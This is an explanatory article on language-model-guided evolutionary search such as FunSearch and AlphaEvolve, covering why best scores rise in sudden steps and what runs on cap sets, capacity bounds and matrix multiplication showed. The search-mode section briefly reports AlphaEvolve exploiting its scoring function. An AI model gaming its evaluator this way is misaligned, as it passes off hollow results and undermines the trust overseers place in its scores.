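# Sudden improvements in evolutionary search guided by language models: what causes them and whether they can be forecast

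## How language-model-guided evolutionary search works, and why its best score climbs in steps

Language-model-guided evolutionary search improves computer programs automatically. A large language model rewrites existing programs, separate software runs and scores each rewrite, and the model then rewrites the programs that scored well. Google DeepMind's FunSearch drew wide attention to the method in 2023 with new results in pure mathematics, and its successor AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work similarly.

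People who run these systems mostly watch the best score that any program has reached so far. It often stays flat for a long stretch and then jumps. A jump may come from a new algorithm, a lucky draw, better constants in an old algorithm, a change that the users made to the set-up, or a mistake in the scoring. The score curve looks much the same in all these cases, but whether anyone could have predicted the jump depends on its cause. Much of the staircase shape would appear even if the proposals never got any better.

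### The search loop

The user supplies an evaluator, which automatically runs and scores each candidate program, and a starting program, which can be trivial. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023), which introduced FunSearch, reports better results when the starting program is a skeleton with only one critical function open to change. Its best-known example is the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain many-dimensional grid with no three points on a line. The skeleton adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The language model rewrites only the function that assigns priorities, which initially gives every point the same priority.

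From there FunSearch repeats a cycle:

1. **Parent selection.** The system draws parent programs from the archive, the stored population of scored programs. The draw is random but favours programs with high scores and, in FunSearch, short ones.
2. **Prompt.** FunSearch copies two parents into a prompt, sorts them by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the bare heading of a version 2. Two parents worked better than one, and further parents added little.
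3. **Proposal.** The language model, here called the proposer, writes the missing version. The result is one proposal: one candidate program that goes to the evaluator.
4. **Evaluation.** The evaluator runs the program on a set of inputs and combines the results into one score, for instance by taking the mean. FunSearch throws away programs that exceed their time or memory limits or return invalid output.
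5. **Archive update.** The surviving program enters the archive with its score and can serve as a parent from then on.

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in four stages and says that all existing systems share it. The paper distinguishes mutation, where the model edits a single parent, from crossover, where it combines ideas from two or more parents. A program's lineage is the chain of parents leading back to the starting program.

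Systems differ in how much code they evolve and how many samples they use. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison from the AlphaEvolve white paper, in which FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines using thousands of samples from a stronger one. A proposal can also take several model calls. In DeepEvolve, the system described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), separate models plan and search the literature, write up the idea, turn it into code and debug the code to produce each candidate. The length of a search can therefore be measured in proposals or in model calls, and a plateau that is long by one measure can be short by the other.

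Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, in which each program in the archive is itself a search procedure. The evaluator gives each program a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best mathematical object it finds in that time. The program can start from the best object that earlier programs found. One slow call to the language model can thus lead to a search through millions of objects, which takes little compute by comparison. Because a high score depends partly on earlier programs' results, a step in the curve does not necessarily mean that the latest program is better than its parents.

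### Islands and grids

A search that always rewrites its best program soon fills its archive with near-copies. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) calls this premature convergence, where parent selection concentrates on an early high scorer and leaves other promising regions unexplored. Most systems counter it by dividing the archive into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

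FunSearch picks an island and then picks parents from it, so all the programs in a prompt come from the same island. At intervals it ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half, and restarts each emptied island with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island. OpenEvolve instead copies top programs between islands without deleting any. Both methods give a line of programs that is still behind time to improve, but in FunSearch that time is limited, because an island in the lower half at the next reset loses all its programs.

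Many systems also sort programs into a grid by their features, an idea from an older algorithm called MAP-Elites. The archive keeps only the best program in each cell. In *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves ranking formulas for search engines, each island has its own grid, whose axes are code length and edit distance from the rest of the population (the number of small text changes that separate them). A new program enters if its cell is empty or if it scores strictly higher than the program already there. A long, unusual program with a middling score can therefore survive even when a short, conventional one scores higher.

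*ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's documentation mentions both ideas but gives little detail, so the open-source systems are a better guide to how the parts fit together. In OpenEvolve, a new program joins its parent's island, takes a cell in that island's grid if it can, and may also enter a separate list of top programs from all islands. The archives can be very small. By default, DeepEvolve holds at most 25 programs across five islands. It picks the best program on the current island as the parent with probability 0.7 and otherwise explores. With five programs per island, a statistic such as "diversity of the archive" is calculated from very few items.

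### Why a running maximum is a staircase

The best-so-far score after t proposals is the largest of the first t scores. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models through one simple version of the loop on eight tasks, tracked this score generation by generation, and called every rise a breakthrough. Since a rise of any size counts, "improvement event" is a more neutral name. A plateau is a stretch of a run without an improvement event. A jump is an improvement event much larger than those just before it, usually after a plateau.

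A running maximum can only stay level or rise, so its graph is a staircase whatever produces the scores. Probability theory describes exactly how long the flat parts should be when the proposals never get better. Suppose each score is an independent draw from one fixed, continuous distribution, as if the proposer received the same prompt every time and the archive had no effect. A draw that exceeds all earlier ones is called a record, and here records are the same as improvement events. Krug gives the central result in *Records in a changing world*: each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the largest, so draw n is a record with probability 1/n. This holds for any continuous distribution, regardless of its shape.

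The expected number of records in n draws is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.577. A thousand draws give about 7.5 records, of which the first hundred draws account for about 5.2, and ten thousand draws give about 9.8. A run of this kind therefore improves often at first and then rarely, even though the quality of its proposals doesn't change.

The waiting times follow from the same symmetry. After n draws, the chance that the next m contain no record is n/(n + m), which is the chance that the largest of all n + m draws is among the first n. That chance is one half when m equals n, so the median wait for the next record is about as long as the whole run so far. After 1,000 proposals, the median wait is 1,000 more, and one run in ten goes at least 9,000 more without a record. As Wergen (2012) notes in the review *Records in stochastic processes*, the average wait is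 infinite because of rare, extremely long waits. Krug points out that the record before a given one falls, on average, about halfway back to the start, but the expected time of the next is infinite, so records are predictable "only with hindsight". Records are also independent of one another, so a recent cluster does not make another record more likely.

The sizes of the steps, unlike their timing, depend on the distribution of scores. According to Wergen, the average gap between successive record values stays constant when the upper tail of the distribution is exponential, shrinks when the tail is thinner, and grows when it is heavier. For scores spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, each record closes on average half of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so steps tend to get smaller. But even in this case, about 31% of improvements are larger than the one before, and nearly 5%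 are more than ten times larger. So if a jump is defined only by comparing an improvement with the one before it, some jumps will appear in pure noise.

In a real search, proposals are supposed to improve over time because good programs become parents. According to record theory, if the average of the draws rises steadily, the chance of a record settles at a constant level instead of shrinking as 1/n, so improvement events keep coming. The number of improvement events is therefore a rough test of whether the proposals are improving. For 1,000 draws from a fixed distribution, the mean number of improvement events is 7.5, and Krug's formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of about 2.4. A run with 30 improvement events is far outside that range, but a run with eight gives no sign that evolution did more than repeated sampling would have done, even if its final score is impressive.

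The same baseline works for searches that proceed in batches. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 generations of ten new candidates each. If scores were drawn from a fixed distribution, generation k would contain a new best with probability 1/k, so about four of the 30 generations would improve on the best score, or somewhat fewer if the initial population also counts. The researchers found that the most successful models improved often and by small amounts, and they contrasted this with the classical pattern of long plateaus and rare large breakthroughs. Long plateaus are therefore common but not universal.

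Some steps occur simply because the score can only take certain values. The size of a cap set, for example, is a whole number, so it can go from 500 to 501 with nothing in between. Discrete scores can also tie, and Wergen's review distinguishes strict records, which must beat the old value, from weak ones, which may equal it. When the scores have a top value, the number of strict records is finite. With ten equally likely scores, a search of unlimited length produces 2.9 strict records on average, after which the best score stays at the maximum. A coarse score also hides progress. Two priority functions that both build a set of 500 points get the same score, even though one may be a single edit away from building 501.

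### A rare algorithm family

Record theory treats all proposals alike. In many problems it is more natural to group programs into algorithm families, which share a basic method and differ in details or constants. Suppose every program in the current family scores about 60, a better family scores about 100, and each proposal has an independent probability p of landing in the better family. The best score then stays near 60 until a proposal lands in the better family, when it jumps by about 40 points in one step.

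If each proposal has probability p = 1/200 of finding the better family, the probability that a run has found it after n proposals is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This probability reaches one half at about 138 proposals, while the mean wait is 200.

| Proposals | Share of runs that have jumped | Average best-so-far score over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 68.9 |
| 100 | 39% | 75.8 |
| 138 | 50% | 80.0 |
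| 200 | 63% | 85.3 |
| 400 | 87% | 94.6 |
| 512 | 92% | 96.9 |

The last column rises smoothly and flattens out, but no single run does. Every run scores either 60 or 100, so no run ever has the average score of 75.8 reached after 100 proposals. The average rises gradually because the runs make their one large step at different, random times. With ten runs, the average still shows ten steps of four points each, but with a hundred the steps are too small to see. Published curves are often averages of this kind. Georgiev and colleagues, for instance, plot means over 10 to 100 AlphaEvolve runs. Such a curve can forecast very well what share of runs will have succeeded by a given point, but it is misleading about what any one run will do in the next hour.

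How well an observer can predict a single run depends on what they know about p. In this model, the hazard, meaning the probability of an improvement event at the next step given that it has not happened yet, is p at every step. If the observer knows that p is 1/200, the median remaining wait is 138 proposals, whether the run has just begun or has already waited 500 proposals. The long wait doesn't make an improvement more likely at the next step, and it is no reason to give up.

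Usually nobody knows p, so a long wait is evidence that p is small. Suppose that 1/200 and 1/2,000 initially seem equally plausible. After 500 proposals without a jump, the probability that p is 1/200 has dropped from 50% to about 9%, and the estimated chance that the next proposal produces a jump has fallen from 1 in 364 to roughly 1 in 1,080, although p itself has not changed. If an observer starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the median remaining wait after n failures is n + 1 proposals.

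That is almost exactly the rule for records, and the two cases are fundamentally the same. Some fixed share of all possible draws would beat the current record. If that share were known, the wait for the next record would have a constant hazard and a finite average, as in the rare-family model. The waits in record theory are long and unpredictable because the share is unknown. Someone who has run the same search fifty times could therefore base a forecast on an estimate of p from those runs, while someone watching a first attempt on an open problem has only the length of the current plateau to go on.

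With a constant hazard, the chance of finding the better family depends only on the total number of proposals, so one run of 1,000 is as likely to find it as ten runs of 100. But *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which tested a reimplementation of FunSearch on three mathematical problems, concludes that long searches gain little and that many shorter ones are far more useful. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise ran several experiments on some problems to get their best results.

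A possible explanation is that p differs between runs, for example because some runs commit early to a family from which they can't reach the better one. Suppose half of all runs have p = 1/200 and the other half have no chance at all. A single run of 1,000 proposals then succeeds about 50% of the time, and running it longer will not help. Ten runs of 100 proposals succeed at least once about 89% of the time. In this setting, a run that has been on a plateau for a long time is probably one of those with no chance.

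### Epochs, drift and ditches

The rare-family model takes p as given and keeps it constant. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary computation worked out what happens in a population during the wait, which helps explain where p comes from. Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield, then both at the Santa Fe Institute, studied what they named epochal dynamics, which *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) defines as long periods of stasis interrupted by sudden bursts of change. They argued that the main mechanism was different from the usual explanation at the time, in which the population sits on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse, until a rare mutant crosses the valley to a higher peak.

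In *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) start from the fact that many different genotypes (strings of zeros and ones in their models) have the same fitness. Genotypes of equal fitness form large connected networks, and a population can move across such a network one mutation at a time without any change in fitness. Each network has a few exits, called portals, to a smaller network of higher fitness. The population drifts until one member reaches a portal by chance. Its descendants take over within a few generations, and drift begins again on the new network. The population's genotypes therefore keep changing even while the fitness curve is flat.

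Their worked example uses strings of 30 bits in three blocks of ten, where fitness is the number of blocks that match a target pattern. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, one has fitness 3, 3,069 have fitness 2, about 3.14 million have fitness 1 and the rest have fitness 0. A population of 250 strings, with a mutation probability of 0.005 per bit, began at fitness 0. It reached fitness 1 around generation 20, fitness 2 around generation 60 and fitness 3 around generation 170. The best fitness was constant between these steps, and the average was also constant for most of each epoch, apart from small fluctuations, so the fitness values alone gave no warning of the next step.

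A population on a true local peak has to get worse before it can get better. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, call this a fitness barrier and distinguish it from an entropy barrier, where the routes to improvement are rare but don't cross a valley. In one comparison, they took a landscape of ten blocks of five bits and added the smallest possible valley, two mutations wide, in front of each improvement. The epochs became 50 to 250 times longer. To make the version without valleys equally slow, they had to lengthen the blocks from five bits to about twelve. A drifting population could therefore examine about 128 times as many configurations in the time it took to cross one small valley.

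Their analysis also shows what makes a valley hard to cross. Let M be the population size, μ the mutation rate per bit, σ the fitness of the peak relative to the valley, and w the width of the valley in mutations. The mean crossing time T scales roughly as

T ∝ (1 / (w! · M · μ)) × (ln σ / μ)^(w − 1)

The formula follows from what happens to mutants that leave the peak. They enter the valley at a rate of about w·μ·M per generation. Each founds a lineage that competes with fitter individuals on the peak and dies out after about 1/ln σ generations. To cross the valley, the lineage needs w − 1 further mutations, all at the right places, but on average it picks up only μ/ln σ, which is far below one. Each additional mutation needed to cross therefore multiplies the wait by a large factor. With μ = 0.003 and a peak twice as fit as the valley, increasing the width from one to two makes the crossing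 about 115 times slower. At width two, raising the peak from twice to four times the valley's fitness only doubles the time. A deep, narrow valley is thus much easier to cross than a shallow, wide one, while the reverse is true for a physical particle that has to get over an energy barrier.

The numbers do not carry over to language models, because Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's mutations flip single bits at random, whereas a language model can use information about a function's purpose to rewrite all of it in one proposal. A change that takes two or ten dependent edits, each harmful alone, may be a single step for the model. The width of a ditch therefore depends on the model as much as on the problem, and a stronger model may face no ditch where a weaker one faces a wide one. The distinction between the two kinds of waiting should still hold, though, and it matters for forecasting. During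 drift, the archive's best score stays the same but its contents change, and those changes can be measured. When progress has to pass through worse programs, the relevant lineages are short-lived and low-scoring, so a summary of the archive's top programs will miss them.

The design of the archive affects both valley crossing and drift. Lineages in a valley die out because they compete with individuals on the peak. A feature grid removes that competition between cells, so a program that is worse than its parent can stay in the archive as long as it is the best in its own cell. Islands offer similar protection to a whole population that has fallen behind. Drift requires programs with equal scores to replace one another. In RankEvolve and OpenEvolve, the archive rejects a new program that only ties with the one in its cell, so drift can continue only through moves into empty cells or cells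 held by lower-scoring programs. Ties are frequent when scores are whole numbers, and this rule could then discard a program that was one edit away from the next step.

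## FunSearch and the cap set record

In the rare-family model, forecasting a jump requires an estimate of p, which requires many runs of the same search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues provided such an estimate for FunSearch's best-known result by running the search 140 times and counting the successes. They also improved a second, related record, but they changed that search partway through after reading the programs it had produced.

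### Cap sets and the greedy program

A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2 and in which no three different points add up to zero. The addition is modulo 3, so a total of 3 or 6 counts as 0. This means that no three of the points lie on a line, if lines that leave the grid on one side come back in on the other. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. With (2,2) added, they would no longer be a cap set, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3) and so form a line. Adding any of the other four points would also complete a line, and no cap set in this grid has more than four points.

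Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only in dimensions one through six, where the sizes are 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

The skeleton calculates a priority for each of the 6,561 points before it places any of them, and it breaks ties in favor of the point that comes first in dictionary order. Because it skips any point that would complete a line, even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set. The priorities can't depend on which points are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that this works so well, and they got no better results when they let programs take the current set into account.

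The starting function ranks all points equally, so the skeleton picks exactly the 2^8 = 256 points that contain no 2. A successful run therefore doubles the score of its starting program.

In the program that reached 512, a point's priority depends heavily on whether its coordinates match in mirrored positions, such as the second and the last. The researchers used this pattern to write out the set by hand. The set has four blocks of 128 points, each with its own rule, and closely resembles the Hill cap, the optimal 112-point set in six dimensions. The program looks more like a new family of algorithm than an old one with better constants, but the finished program does not show how large the last step was.

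### Four runs in 140

FunSearch used Codey, a Google coding model built on PaLM 2, to propose programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took around a million samples. In dimension eight, four of the 140 runs (2.9%) found a cap set of size 512.

If each run independently has a 4 in 140 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (136/140)^k. This probability passes 50% at 24 runs and 95% at 104. With only four successes, however, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.8% to 7.2%, so a 95% chance of success could require as few as 41 runs or as many as about 380. The researchers estimated that reproducing a two-million-sample experiment on a related problem would cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing. At that price, 104 runs would cost roughly $83,000 to $146,000.

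From these figures alone, the best forecast for a single run is that it will fail. That forecast is right 97% of the time, but it doesn't help identify the runs that will succeed. Doing so would require a warning sign that rarely appears in failed runs. If a sign appeared in all four successful runs and in only 10% of the failures, it would appear in about 18 of the 140 runs, and fewer than one in four of those would reach 512. The published figures are also final sizes, so they give the chance that a whole run succeeds but don't show when the four runs reached 512, which is needed to calculate the hazard within a run.

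The low success rate is specific to the cap set problem. In online bin packing, where a program must put each item into a bin before it sees the next one, all ten runs beat the two standard methods. A forecast that uses FunSearch's success rate on one problem to predict its rate on another could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

### How a symmetry moved the capacity bound

The second record concerns very high dimensions. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like C^n, where the constant C is called the capacity. Mathematicians have proved that C is at most 2.756, and they raise the lower bound by constructing large cap sets. A set of s points in n dimensions implies that C is at least s^(1/n). This record is separate from the 512-point set, which gives a bound of only 2.181, less than the 2.196 from the old 112-point set and well below the 2.2180 that mathematicians had already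 reached by other means.

The better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set contains vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s that all have the same number of non-zero entries, but each in a different combination of positions. Any three of the vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a non-zero number. A full-size set has one vector for every possible combination of positions. FunSearch again evolved a priority function inside a greedy skeleton. With 12 positions and 7 non-zero entries, it found a full-size set of 792 vectors in three of five runs. This raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184 without human help beyond the original set-up.

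Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program. To make its pattern clearer, they ran FunSearch again from that program, this time subtracting a tiny penalty from the score for every high-priority vector that the skeleton rejected. The new program was longer but easier to interpret. It treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged. The researchers confirmed that the finished set had the same symmetry, which wasn't guaranteed because the greedy skeleton could have skipped a vector and kept its rotated copy.

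The researchers guessed that large symmetric sets existed in higher dimensions and rewrote the program skeleton to build only those. This reduced the options for each group of three positions from 27 to seven basic patterns.

| Positions | Non-zero entries | Method | Lower bound on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | Earlier work with a logic solver | 2.2180 |
| 12 | 7 | FunSearch, all vectors | 2.2184 |
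| 15 | 10 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 2.2194 |
| 21 | 15 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 2.2200 |
| 24 | 17 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only | 2.2202 |

The original search accounts for 0.0004 of the total gain of 0.0022, and the restricted search for the remaining 0.0018. More proposals could not have given the original search the larger gain, because with 24 positions its skeleton would have had to list 3^24 vectors, about 282 billion. Their priorities alone would fill more than a terabyte of memory, and each program had a limit of 5 gigabytes. The symmetric skeleton starts from 7^8 combinations, or about 5.8 million. In the rare-family model, p was zero until the researchers changed the skeleton, so no statistic of the archive could have predicted the later success.

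The search still deserves part of the credit for the larger gain, because it supplied the clue. All three of the full-size sets it found with 12 positions were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. Three sets picked at random would all be symmetric less than once in a million tries. The researchers' explanation is that symmetric solutions need shorter programs, which FunSearch favours, and that language models tend to write code with the regularities of human code.

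The restricted problem wasn't easy either. With 15 positions, FunSearch found the full-size set of 3,003 vectors in two of five runs, using about two million programs. It found no full-size set in five runs that kept sampling from the initial prompt instead of evolving the programs, or in five runs with a single island. Five runs per variant are too few to rank the variants by successes alone, but the complete system also had better average scores. When random code edits replaced the language model, no run got within 240 vectors of the full size, even after more than 50 million programs.

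### Later capacity bounds

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) took the symmetric search further. The language model writes a program with several options marked at certain places, such as three possible values for a constant. A separate procedure then tries combinations of options and favours those that have scored well, so one model call can lead to a great many evaluations. The program behind the paper's best result had 3^31 variants, about 600 trillion.

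X-evolve reached a bound of 2.2203 with 27 positions, working within the symmetry that the FunSearch team had discovered. The gains shrank as positions were added, with the bound rising by 0.0006 from 15 to 21 positions, 0.0002 from 21 to 24, and 0.0001 from 24 to 27.

Other mathematicians had already passed that value by the time X-evolve appeared. *Past and Future of the Cap Set Problem* (Croot, Lev and Pach, 2024) lists a bound of 2.2208 from a manuscript by Eric Naslund. Some later papers overlook it. For example, *Algebraic capsets* (Grace and Voloch, 2026) still gives 2.2202 as the best bound. The preprint *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) credits Naslund with 2.22175 and claims a bound above 2.2292 for a new construction. If the proof holds, the gain over Naslund's bound is more than three times FunSearch's total gain. It comes from a new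 way of building the sets rather than from a longer search for admissible sets.

### Reaching 512 again

X-evolve also found cap sets of size 512 in eight dimensions, in three of five runs with at most 20,000 model calls each. If the true success rate were still 4 in 140, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be about 1 in 4,500, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Its cause is harder to identify because Zhai and colleagues changed several things at once.

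One of the changes was a rule for restarts. Each run consisted of four parallel searches, and after every 3,200 calls the system deleted the two worst and started them again from scratch. Without this rule, none of five runs reached 512. The researchers conclude that restarts help a search escape from dead ends, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that restarts only give each run more attempts. A run with restarts gets up to 16 starts, though the last ones have little time, while a run without them gets four. If each start had the same 5.6% chance of success, three successes in five runs would be typical with restarts, and all 20 starts in the five runs without restarts would fail about a third of the time.

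Another change was a prompt hint that the score depends on relationships between certain entries, including those at positions i and −i, where −i is Python's notation for counting from the end. The published FunSearch program relies on this mirror relationship. Whatever its origin, the hint gave the model part of the answer that Codey had to find without a hint.

The newer models may also have reached 512 points by recalling a published solution. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, whose first author, Jordan Ellenberg, also worked on FunSearch, warns that any model trained after the FunSearch paper came out in December 2023 may have had the record-breaking program in its training data. Recall can't explain Codey's result, because nobody had published a 512-point set before then. It also can't explain X-evolve's larger admissible sets, which were new, but it could explain X-evolve's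 512-point cap sets. Zhai and colleagues report that their three sets differ from one another, and the five failures without restarts show that the hint and the newer models were not enough to make success routine. A model could still have learned the key idea from the published program.

Stronger models are a less likely explanation. In X-evolve's comparison on a different problem, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer calls on average than one with 400 billion, and a single model needed from 736 to 4,199 calls depending on the random seed. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* found little connection between a model's price and its results. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which applied FunSearch to another problem in combinatorics, reports no noticeable benefit from occasional trials of larger models, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

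The reimplementation in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* did not reach 512. Seven models made eight short runs each, and the best score was 448, which three runs reached with two different models. Because 448 is 112 × 4, the size of the cap set obtained by combining the best sets in six and two dimensions, these runs may have stopped at a known construction. Although the models may have seen the published program, they did not reproduce it. But the 56 failures are weak evidence about the success rate. Even if each run had the original one-in-35 chance of reaching 512, all 56 would fail about one time in five, and these runs were much smaller than the original ones, with most costing less than a dollar.

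## AlphaEvolve and problems where the record moved

FunSearch could rewrite only one short function, so the larger gain on the capacity bound came only after people rewrote the rest of the program. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite almost everything except the evaluator (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), so a single proposal can make larger changes. Several of its documented records still improved only after a user changed the prompt, the score or the problem statement.

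### What one proposal can change

The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may edit, which can be anywhere in a codebase and in any programming language. The proposer usually returns a list of edits (a diff) instead of a whole new program. Each edit contains an exact passage of the current code and its replacement. A single proposal can therefore change both an optimizer and its settings, even if either change alone would lower the score.

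FunSearch showed the language model two earlier functions, while an AlphaEvolve prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores. Users can add instructions, equations or entire research papers to the prompt. The model also writes some of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate archive, a process Novikov and colleagues call meta-prompt evolution.

AlphaEvolve uses two models to propose candidates. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many of them, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggests better ones, which the researchers say can lead to breakthroughs. If so, a proposal from Pro is more likely to produce a jump than one from Flash, and the chance of a jump in the next hour depends on how often the run calls Pro.

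AlphaEvolve can also use much more computation to evaluate a program, around 100 compute-hours, whereas FunSearch needed an evaluator that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can drop weak programs after an easy first test, and its evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often improves the one the user cares about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, and so give the model more varied examples.

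### Removing one component at a time

Novikov and colleagues tested which components matter by running ablations, experiments that switch off one part of a system at a time. They tested five reduced versions on matrix multiplication. One gave the model the same starting program every time, so nothing could evolve. The others removed the added context from the prompts, removed the meta-prompts, used only a small model, or let AlphaEvolve edit only the loss function (the formula that measures error) instead of the whole file. They tested only the versions without evolution and without context on a second problem, kissing numbers, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. They conclude that every component contributes significantly.

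The ablation plots show the score against the share of the compute budget used, but each curve is an average over all the targets tried, and each setting had only three runs. Averaging hides steps here just as it does in the rare-family model. A component could raise the average curve by making jumps more frequent or by speeding up the small improvements between them, and the result might look the same. The ablations therefore show that the components help, but not whether they cause jumps.

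### Forty-eight multiplications instead of 49

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice, first on blocks and then inside them, gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. That remained the record for real or complex numbers for 56 years. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. With recursion, the number of multiplications for n × n matrices grows like n^2.807 under Strassen's method and n^2.792 under the new one.

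An algorithm of this kind computes a set of products, each multiplying a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's. Every entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. With 48 products, there are 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights to choose, which must satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. Mathematicians describe this as writing a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, as a sum of 48 simple terms. The smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank.

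AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the multiplication algorithm's weights by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes, from several random starting points, and rounded the weights to multiples of one half so that the algorithm would be exact. The score combined the smallest number of multiplications found for each size with the fraction of random starts that reached it.

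The record counts multiplications, so it can only change in whole steps, such as from 49 to 48. The evaluator's score can change by smaller amounts. Suppose one program reaches 49 from 5% of its random starts and a later one reaches it from 60%. The record stays at 49, but the second program scores higher and is more likely to become a parent. Progress on another matrix size can also raise the score. Each gradient search also has an error that can shrink gradually while the program still fails to produce an exact solution. The fall from 49 to 48 is therefore not evidence that the underlying progress was sudden. A log of the scores and errors might have given some warning that the record alone did not.

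Novikov and colleagues publish one example of how a search program changed over 15 mutations. The edits replaced the optimizer, added random noise in several places and increased the number of tunable settings from two to 13. They also added a penalty that pulls weights towards whole and half numbers. Without such a penalty, a search may find weights that almost solve the equations but stop working once the evaluator rounds them. An edit that turns these near misses into exact solutions could improve the record a lot while changing the search only modestly. The 48-multiplication result depends on using complex numbers, but the starting program in this example already used them, so that choice came from the people who wrote it.

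AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes: seven by one multiplication, five by two and two by three. At least one of these results follows from another. Multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix now takes 96 multiplications instead of 98, because a 4 × 8 matrix is two 4 × 4 matrices side by side and the new 4 × 4 method, which takes 48 multiplications, can be used twice. The 4 × 4 result came from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes the researchers improved the results further by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

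### Records beaten, matched and missed

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. A later study by Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues covers 67 problems and also describes the failures. The table shows some of its results.

| Quantity | Best earlier value | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
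|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | Beaten |
| First autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | Beaten after a hint |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.961 | Beaten in two stages |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Beaten after a hint |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | Beaten |
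| Energy of 306 electrons on a sphere (lower is better) | 43,862.5698 | 43,862.5698 | Matched |
| Spacing of 200 points on a sphere (higher is better) | 0.26099 | 0.26082 | Missed |
| Uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | Missed |
| Hardy–Littlewood constant (higher is better) | 1.5675 | 1.533 | Missed despite hints |

The amount of search AlphaEvolve needed to match a known result varied widely. For some classical inequalities, it proposed the optimal function, such as a bell curve, within one or two iterations. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the language model recognizing the problem. Such a run has one jump at the very start and no plateau before it. The electron problem took about an hour for fewer than 50 electrons and around ten hours for larger numbers.

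In other cases the plateau may never end. The researchers looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including Sendov's conjecture about the roots of polynomials, and found none. If a conjecture is true, it has no counterexample, so p is zero for any model and any length of run. The score curve would look the same if the conjecture were false but its counterexample were hard to find.

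### Evolving a construction or a search

In search mode, which produced most of the numerical records, each program looks for a good object within a time limit. Georgiev and colleagues adopted this approach after they failed on the first problem of their project, where they had asked AlphaEvolve to propose a mathematical function directly. Each model call yielded only one function, so they had the evaluator try thousands of fixed variations of it. The results were poor because the researchers had designed the variations themselves and AlphaEvolve could not evolve them. It eventually exploited the scoring instead.

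In the alternative, which the researchers call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that builds a good object for any size n, and scores each program on many sizes. This can produce a formula that people can understand and prove. When asked to stack n blocks so that they extend as far as possible over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve found the correct general solution in one or two iterations.

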